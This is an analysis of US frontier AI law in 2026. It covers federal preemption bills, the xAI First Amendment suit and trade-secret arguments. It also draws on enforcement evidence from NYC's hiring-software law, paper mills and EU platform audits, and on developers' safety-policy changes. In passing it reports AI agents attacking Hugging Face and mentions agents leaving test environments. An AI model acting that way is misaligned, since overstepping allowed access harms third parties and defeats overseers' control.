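Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act on 4 June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill's three-year ban would also cover AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data. In a letter opposing the ban, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use it in court to get state measures struck down. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that the bill turned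 the current floor under state AI laws into "a federal ceiling".

The frontier provisions went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the House referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the bill is meant to displace laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting.

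The word "new" could lead to a separate lawsuit, in which California could argue that it protects a law already in force when Congress acts. The sponsors' summary suggests otherwise, because a clause aimed at SB 53 would not affect that law if it covered only future ones. A court might still give more weight to the words Congress enacted than to a summary.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would preempt much of the states' own law but let state attorneys general enforce a stronger federal law. The bill allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which would settle the dispute over whether a continuing breach counts once or daily. Participating states could also seek an injunction for breaches of the bill's independent verification rules. The main penalty clauses in the three state laws don't mention injunctions.

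Under those verification rules, however, the US attorney general could take control of a case. If the federal government sued first, a state couldn't sue the same developer over the same violations while the federal case continued. If the state had sued first, a later federal case would pause the state's case. The pause would end if the federal case closed without a binding resolution on the merits. A weak federal settlement, such as one from an administration friendly to the company, might therefore stop a state from seeking a tougher result.

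The bill would not preempt generally applicable laws, so it shouldn't stop California's current suit against OpenAI, which relies on unfair competition and nuisance law. California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since whistleblowing isn't among the three subjects the bill would preempt. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft included federal whistleblower protections, but the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act lists none.

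### What the midterm elections changed

Trahan is now rewriting the bill. On 19 November she released an outline that calls for "floor preemption", which would let a state law stand if it protected people more than the federal law did. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

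A federal floor would help the states, but courts would have to decide what "more protective" means. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents but has detailed whistleblower protections. If a federal law had a shorter deadline and weaker whistleblower rules, a judge would have to decide whether to compare each duty separately or the laws as a whole. Trahan hasn't released the full text, which might specify which comparison applies.

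Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and take control in January. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The new majority seems unlikely to limit how strict state laws can be. But it will have only 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto a bill that leaves stronger state laws in place. Congress will most likely not displace the three state laws in 2027, though another serious AI incident could change that quickly.

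### The First Amendment and xAI's lawsuit

The First Amendment protects companies from some laws that force them to speak. In late 2025, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on this ground to block enforcement of AB 2013. That law requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of the data used to develop them. According to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI also brought claims under the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect property and due process. The company says the law forces it to speak and reveals its trade secrets to competitors.

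The federal district court denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked AB 2013 while the case continued. To get one, a company normally has to show that it is likely to win and would suffer harm that money can't repair later. The court let California keep enforcing the law but didn't decide whether it is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in California and eight other western states. New York and Illinois are in different circuits, so a win for xAI in the Ninth Circuit wouldn't automatically affect their laws.

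Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a state can generally require a company to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells, as long as the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. Forcing a company to express an opinion on a disputed subject is much harder to justify. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably done this unlawfully when it made social media companies report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech and disinformation.

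SB 53 and AB 2013 both make developers publish information about their own products. But AB 2013's data summary is mainly factual, while SB 53's safety framework and the risk summaries in its transparency reports also contain predictions and judgements. A developer could argue that the state is forcing it to discuss "catastrophic risk", a contested idea, in terms the legislature chose. California could answer that the developer sets its own thresholds and can say it considers the danger small. The state could add that weapons and cyberattacks are matters of public safety, unlike the political arguments over online speech. California has the better argument, but SB 53 is more vulnerable to this challenge than AB 2013 because it requires developers to publish judgements about risk.

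Other parts of SB 53 are less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Governments routinely require companies to report accidents to regulators, and SB 53's incident reports are confidential. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so most of the ban on false statements should survive. The duty to follow a framework is also easier to defend because it regulates conduct as well as speech.

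A court could therefore strike down the duty to publish the framework and leave the rest of the law in place. The attorney general might then need a subpoena to learn what a company had promised, and outside groups couldn't compare those promises with its behaviour. The same reasoning could limit Congress, because the First Amendment applies to federal disclosure laws too.

### Trade secrets and redactions

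xAI's complaint calls AB 2013 "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The argument is that a carefully chosen data set gives a model an advantage only while rivals don't know what is in it. The Supreme Court accepted in 1984 that a trade secret can be property protected by the Fifth Amendment, so a law that destroys one might require the state to pay compensation. In the same case, however, the Court rejected the claim for information that a pesticide company had submitted knowing that the government could disclose it.

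This argument is weaker against the frontier AI laws because they let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, whereas AB 2013 has no general permission to redact. A developer challenging SB 53 would have to explain why redaction wouldn't solve its problem. It could argue that even the required description of what it removed might help a rival, but it can limit that description to protect its secrets.

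Allowing generous redactions makes a law easier to defend in court but harder to enforce. A company could black out the test results that would show whether it kept a promise, and a state attorney general who doubted the redaction would have to investigate. The FRONTIER Act, a bill, would create a quicker process for the independent verifiers' reports it requires. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask a new under secretary of commerce to review a redaction. The under secretary would have 30 days to decide and could read the unredacted report.

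### How states reduce conflict with each other and with federal law

The states' best answer to the complaint that their frontier AI laws form a patchwork is that the laws use nearly the same definitions, so one framework can satisfy all three. Utah's failed bill used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

The FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold and most of the same definition of catastrophic risk, but it defines large developers differently. A large developer would need only $50 million in revenue, but also at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A heavily funded laboratory with few customers could be large under federal law but not state law. The sponsors' summary also lists theft of model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents even if no one is injured, so the federal law would cover some events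 that state laws do not.

All three state laws have clauses that accept an equivalent federal standard, which would also avoid duplicate work if a federal rule arrives. A state can defer to the federal standard without necessarily losing its power to enforce. New York, for example, could still penalise a developer that broke the federal standard it had chosen to follow. But the clauses have no effect until a suitable federal standard exists and the state accepts it.

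### The White House accord and the FTC inquiry

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. These resemble some of Illinois's audit requirements. The accord is voluntary, though Trump described it as "morally binding". Because no statute requires companies to follow it, no regulator or court can penalise a company for ignoring it.

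Because the accord isn't law, it can't preempt a state law or excuse a company from following one. It could still matter indirectly. If a company falsely told customers that it had an external auditor, a state attorney general or the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive under existing law.

The day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The FTC enforces a general federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and can demand documents. These powers may be useful when companies have made public promises about safety. But the FTC usually can't obtain civil penalties for a first breach. More often, the result is an order or settlement that restricts the company's future conduct, with penalties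 for violating it. An FTC investigation doesn't stop a state from pursuing its own case.

### One national standard or several state laws?

Industry groups want a single set of national AI rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Both figures cover AI laws of every kind, so they are very weak evidence of the cost of three similar laws that apply to a handful of developers.

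In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, makes a more careful case. He says the important question is whether the country has a "harmonized national approach", and that preemption isn't the real objective. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte similarly presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state laws while still requiring audits and incident reports. The argument is reasonable for frontier models, because a catastrophe wouldn't be confined to one state and a federal agency could hire experts that most states can't afford.

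Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, defends the states as "laboratories of democracy" that can test ideas before Congress adopts them. He accepts a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposes a broad freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. The audit requirement is an example of state experimentation that a freeze in 2025 would have prevented. California and New York left it out of their laws, Illinois later adopted one, and the FRONTIER Act now includes one too.

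OpenAI wants stronger federal and state rules. Reuters reported on 9 September 2026 that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety rules, weeks after it asked California to add monitoring and security duties to SB 53. A year earlier, it had lobbied against SB 53 and warned Governor Newsom that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, makes much the same argument against OpenAI's new position. He says the extra staff and technology could create a regulatory "moat" that protects established companies from competition (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI says its stronger safeguards have caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A rule that imposed the same costs on rivals would help OpenAI even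 if the rule was also good for safety, and Kimura accepts that both can be true.

How much the rule would protect OpenAI depends on which companies it covers. SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so they wouldn't apply to a typical start-up. OpenAI's largest competitors can afford monitoring as easily as it can. The companies most likely to struggle are those just above the threshold, or smaller frontier developers if legislators extended the new duties to them. Legislators could limit OpenAI's advantage by keeping the threshold and requiring a result, such as detecting when an agent leaves its test environment, rather than the particular technology OpenAI already uses.

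## Does enforcement design change what companies do?

Enforcement changes companies' behavior when they expect an official to notice a breach and penalize them for it. The best evidence comes from factories, because no company appears to have paid a penalty under a frontier AI law. New York City's law on hiring software and the EU's audits of online platforms are closer in subject to frontier AI laws, but they mostly show how companies can satisfy a disclosure duty, or seem to, without changing much else.

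### A disclosure law with few visible results

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use software to help choose job applicants or candidates for promotion. Since July 2023, these employers have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check the software for racial and sex bias, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the software. The law sets no limit on how biased the software may be and, like the frontier AI laws, relies on publication to improve conduct.

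An employer that breaks the law risks a civil penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites and recruitment pages of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job seeker might. They searched in October and November 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). The rates were similar among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, of which 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

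The 95% of employers that posted nothing didn't necessarily break the law. They might not use hiring software, might have decided that the law didn't apply, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Local Law 144 covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can use identical software and only one fall under the law, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

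The researchers call this "null compliance". Outsiders can only count the companies that visibly complied, so they can't tell how many broke the law.

There are signs that some employers hid bad results. The audits report an "impact ratio", which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

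An employer may have good financial reasons not to publish a bad result, because publishing it could help someone win a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than the city's penalty. One violation lasting a whole year would cost at most $547,500, although the law doesn't specify whether to count violations by system, applicant or job posting. Frontier developers face a milder version of this problem, since OpenAI's critics took much of their evidence from its own system card.

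The law changed what some employers did. One told the researchers that it used AI hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers had avoided the tools "even in the absence of enforcement". The law probably caused these decisions, because the employers were responding to its requirements. Whether applicants benefited depends on whether the managers who replaced the software were fairer.

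Gerchick et al. (2025) later found more audits, collecting 44 reports that were public by early November 2024 and covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some of the increase may be because they tried to find every public audit instead of checking a sample of employers.

### When the enforcer barely looks

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, and in December 2025 judged the enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the right agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer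 accused of breaking the law.

City officials had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how companies posted the results. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

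How officials chose the 32 companies may matter more than what they missed. They took the names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with public audits. Officials therefore checked only employers that had posted an audit, so an employer that wanted to avoid attention was safer posting nothing.

It isn't clear how much of this was due to the law itself. According to *Null Compliance*, Local Law 144 gives the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that the comptroller found the law does allow such enforcement, but officials rarely used it. The comptroller's view probably deserves more weight, because it followed interviews with the agency and a review of its procedures. If the comptroller is right, the main failure was in how the city used its powers, and a better-drafted law might have made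 little difference.

The agency fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It refused to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints and loses most of them is unlikely to find such evidence.

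The city now takes enforcement more seriously. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the agency's budget, staff and technical capabilities, and that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decisions an early focus. If many more employers now post audits under the same law, that would be fairly good evidence that the enforcer matters more than the law's wording.

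Neither the students' search nor the comptroller's audit had a comparison group, so neither shows how employers would have behaved under a stronger enforcer. The audit did show that city officials overlooked problems in documents they had already read, which higher penalties wouldn't have fixed.

Frontier developers are much easier to watch. Brookings, a think tank, estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, so journalists would quickly notice if Google or OpenAI had no safety framework. But outsiders may still struggle to tell who is covered. Brookings also says that no current model meets the law's computing threshold, which is hard to reconcile with its estimate because a company is covered only if it has trained, or started training, such a model. The statement also conflicts with the projection Crowell & Moring cited, of a handful of models above the threshold in July 2026.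 Companies rarely publish exact computing totals, so a developer near the threshold could post nothing and outsiders wouldn't know whether it was covered. New York's public list of registered developers should reduce this uncertainty.

Null compliance will be a bigger problem for incident reports than for audits, because incident reports are confidential. A researcher can see that an employer has posted no audit and ask why, but the public won't know when a developer has filed no incident report.

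### How one fine affected other paper mills

A fine can influence companies other than the one fined. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills in the United States, using records from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had a permit that limited two common types of water pollution, and had to report its discharges monthly. State agencies enforced most of the permits, and regional offices of the federal Environmental Protection Agency enforced the rest.

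The researchers estimated each mill's monthly probability of exceeding its limits after a fine and compared it with their model's prediction without one. In the year after any mill was fined, the probability of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state. Nearly all of that fall came from an effect shared by all the state's mills, and the extra effect on the fined mill was too small to distinguish from chance. Mills seem to have inferred from a neighbour's fine that the regulator had become stricter.

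| Enforcement action | Number in the records | Effect in the following year | Effect in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 24 | About 64% fewer violations across the state, before any extra effect on the fined mill | About 27% fewer, but the estimate could be due to chance |
| Formal order or notice without a fine | 44 | None detected | None detected |
| Inspection | 2,132 | Fewer violations at the inspected mill; a smaller effect than a fine | Little or none |

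The fines were modest, averaging $48,000, and the smallest was $500. A fine that was 10% larger reduced the probability of a violation by only about 1% more, which suggests that the regulator's willingness to fine anyone mattered more than the amount.

Regulators didn't hand out fines at random, so the study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment like the one in Gujarat. The improvement is hard to explain as bad periods ending on their own, because those periods lasted no more than about three months, while the average fine came more than five months after the violation. Shimshack and Ward also controlled for inspections, production and lasting differences between mills. But a state that starts fining companies may also become stricter in ways that the records don't capture. The estimate also depends on only 24 fines, from eight of the 23 authorities. The fines probably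 caused much of the improvement, though its exact size is uncertain.

Mills might also have responded to a fine by falsifying their reports. The researchers compared months with and without an inspector present and found no sign of this. Employees had a strong reason to be truthful, since they could go to prison for deliberately misreporting.

There are only a few frontier developers, so each would hear about a penalty against another. A first fine under SB 53, even a small one, would show them that the attorney general reads safety frameworks and is willing to go to court. But the maximum penalty would still be small compared with the gain from an early release, so the fine would improve compliance most for duties that are easy to meet, such as filing a report on time.

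The mills' regulators also had better information. They received a number from each mill every month, compared it with the permit limit, and inspected each mill about once a year. States with frontier AI laws have no numerical limits to apply and no routine inspections.

A company's size may affect which kinds of enforcement it responds to. In *When and why do plants comply?* (2005), Gray and Shadbegian examined air pollution at 116 pulp and paper mills between 1979 and 1990. Enforcement improved compliance overall, once they allowed for regulators' tendency to focus on certain plants. Mills with larger owners responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. This is a reason to expect formal action to influence a rich developer more than routine inspections would, although the paper companies of the 1980s were much smaller than today's technology companies. "Other" enforcement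 is also a broad category, so the result is weak evidence about fines specifically.

The finding on formal notices should concern the European Commission, whose AI Office prefers to try dialogue with developers first. AI developers might take a warning more seriously than a paper mill did, because the Commission can follow it with a much larger fine or remove a model from the market. But that depends on developers believing that the Commission will use those powers.

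### What yearly audits of online platforms changed

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) shows how very rich companies respond to compulsory audits. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year (Compact, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*). If the auditor's opinion isn't positive, the report must include recommendations (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025). The first reports came out in late 2024 and covered 19 services. Google and Meta, which own several of them, also develop frontier models.

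The overall results looked severe. KPMG, which did some of the audits, counted adverse or qualified opinions for 18 of the 19 services. A qualified opinion means the auditor found compliance except on certain points.

Auditors were much less critical of platforms' compliance with the most important duties, which require them to assess and reduce "systemic risks" to matters such as public health, civic debate and fundamental rights. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports and found that only X, formerly Twitter, received a negative opinion on these duties. The two counts are compatible because an overall opinion covers every duty, so failing one can make the overall opinion negative.

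Most auditors checked whether a platform had documented a process for assessing risk and linked each risk to a safeguard, but they rarely asked whether its conclusions were sensible. For example, the DSA requires a new assessment before a platform launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on its risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do one, but avoided suggesting that a particular launch should have had one. This left the platforms largely free to define the standard themselves.

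Audits of simpler duties had problems too. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied how auditors of the same 19 services checked platforms' disclosures and found significant difficulties in verifying them. Albert adds that researchers struggled to work out which methods and evidence the auditors had used.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the exception. It found that X had not properly examined how its recommendation systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X told FTI that it had assessed its data risks separately but never produced the assessment. X then refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the European Commission was already investigating the same duties and might reach a different conclusion.

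For the second audit, X hired another firm, BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold an opinion in many cases where the Commission is investigating the duty being audited. The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had followed this advice in the first round, and BDO followed it for X. Its report therefore reached no conclusion on duties that FTI had found X was breaking.

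The DSA allows a company to change auditors, and some other EU laws require it. There is no direct proof that X wanted a more lenient firm. Still, only two of the 19 services changed auditors, and X did so just after receiving the most critical report, so Albert's suspicion seems reasonable.

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for breaking transparency duties. The audits can't have prompted the case, because the Commission opened it in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports. The Commission has to base its fines on its own findings. It might have used FTI's report as background, but it has not explained what weight it gives to audits. Its investigation of X's systemic-risk duties was still open when it announced the fine.

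There is little sign yet that the audits made platforms safer. The second round covered 23 services, and content moderation drew more negative opinions than any other subject, according to KPMG. TikTok withdrew a rewards programme from the EU after failing to assess its risks before launch, but Albert doesn't credit an auditor with the withdrawal. Because the DSA imposed audits on every large platform at once, researchers have no similar group of unaudited platforms for comparison. The audits may have encouraged better record-keeping, and some platforms may have fixed problems before their auditors arrived.

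These results carry over to frontier developers better than the paper-mill study does, because the companies are similarly rich and choose their own auditors. Illinois's audits are likely to produce the same focus on procedure, since auditors check whether a developer followed its own framework. The statute requires a finding on whether the developer "substantially complied", which leaves auditors less room to withhold an opinion. But an auditor could still argue that it can't responsibly make that finding while a state is suing the developer. This could be a problem in the first year of audits if California's case against OpenAI is still running in 2028. Illinois could avoid it by making clear that a pending case doesn't excuse an auditor from making the finding, and by requiring a developer that changes auditors to explain why.

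### What frontier developers published

SB 53 has clearly led companies to produce documents. On 19 December 2025, 13 days before the law took effect, Anthropic published a framework written to comply with it. The company said in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that it had endorsed the law because developers should be open about how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and it praised the law for leaving developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures. The framework's publication doesn't show that Anthropic tested its models differently afterwards.

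The major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, so the law did not create the practice. It added required topics and a penalty for breaking the promises developers make.

The critical reviews of OpenAI's framework by Coggins and colleagues and ailabwatch can't show whether that contribution mattered, because both covered a version written before SB 53 became law. But a reviewer could use them as a baseline, applying the same questions to later versions to see whether more of the promises had become firm.

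Checking whether companies follow their frameworks is harder than reading the frameworks. In August 2026, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan couldn't tell whether any of the companies were following theirs. Her problem differed somewhat from the New York students' because everyone knew which companies to look at, but the result was similar.

### Keeping some promises outside the law

Anthropic has a compliance framework that meets its duty under SB 53 and a separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy that sets out how it will handle increasingly capable models. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project, by contrast, concerned the company's main safety policy.

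SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to follow its "frontier AI framework", so a stricter promise that appears only in another policy is harder to enforce. The attorney general would have to argue that the policy is part of the framework, or that the company misled the public about it. The company could also drop the promise without publishing the justification that SB 53 requires for a material change to the framework.

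A company can have good reasons to keep its voluntary safety policy separate from the framework the law requires. The policy can include goals the company might not meet, and a short compliance document is easier for officials to check. Without a separate policy, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise only the minimum everywhere. But readers may assume that every promise on the company's website is legally enforceable. The company could prevent this by marking which commitments belong to the framework.

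### Anthropic's change to its pause pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy is built around documents that Anthropic calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. It gives more prominence to the company's plans for explaining its safety work but makes a weaker promise to act.

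The argument for the new condition is that if a developer pauses while a rival is close behind, the rival can take the lead and the dangerous work continues. That is reasonable, but the condition makes the pledge least useful when competition is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

SB 53's penalties are an alternative explanation for the rewrite, but the facts don't support it very well. The rewrite did come less than eight weeks after the law began to penalise broken promises, and critics of self-written rules had predicted that companies would respond to penalties by promising less. But Anthropic had already published a separate document for SB 53, so a promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy carried less legal risk. The maximum penalty is also trivial compared with the cost of a long pause.

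OpenAI's framework is further evidence that competition mattered more. OpenAI wrote its own exception for rivals' releases before SB 53 became law, so competition can weaken promises even when prosecutors aren't involved.

Competition also gives a company a commercial reason to avoid pausing. A promise to pause costs it no revenue while its models are too weak to trigger the pause, but becomes expensive as they improve. Anthropic may have believed that pausing alone would do little good and also have wanted to avoid the commercial loss. Outsiders can't easily separate the two motives, because either could have led to the same rewrite.

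SB 53 probably wouldn't have preserved the pledge even if the pledge had been in Anthropic's compliance framework, because Anthropic could lawfully have changed the framework by disclosing and justifying the change. A law that holds companies to their current promises gives them no reason to keep a promise that has become burdensome.

Other changes since SB 53 took effect are just as hard to attribute to enforcement. During the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI promised to clarify its framework after public criticism, but the attorney general had not announced any action. Clearer wording would make the framework easier to enforce, but it would also confirm the narrower duty OpenAI had argued for.

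OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and in August 2026 it asked California for a stricter law. It made that request before the attorney general's formal investigation and lawsuit, so neither can explain it. The attack and the publicity around it are better explanations. Fear of enforcement could also have contributed, because state attorneys general wrote to the company that month.

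### A better test from 2027

New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January, but they won't allow a clean comparison between companies, because the same few developers will be subject to both laws and to California's. If every large developer changes its framework that winter, the cause could be a new law, a new model or a scandal.

Smaller frontier developers offer one possible comparison, because they also have to publish transparency reports but don't face the main penalties until their revenue passes $500 million. If a company's reports became more complete soon after it crossed that line, while those of similar companies below it stayed the same, the threat of penalties would be a plausible cause. There may be too few such companies for firm conclusions, and a growing company might improve its reports anyway because it could afford more staff.

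Researchers can also track individual promises by archiving every version of each framework and recording whether each commitment names a trigger, an action and a deadline. They could then check whether those details disappeared or became firmer after a state opened an investigation or won a penalty. Doing the same for companies' voluntary policies would show whether firm promises were disappearing or only moving to documents that prosecutors can't easily enforce.
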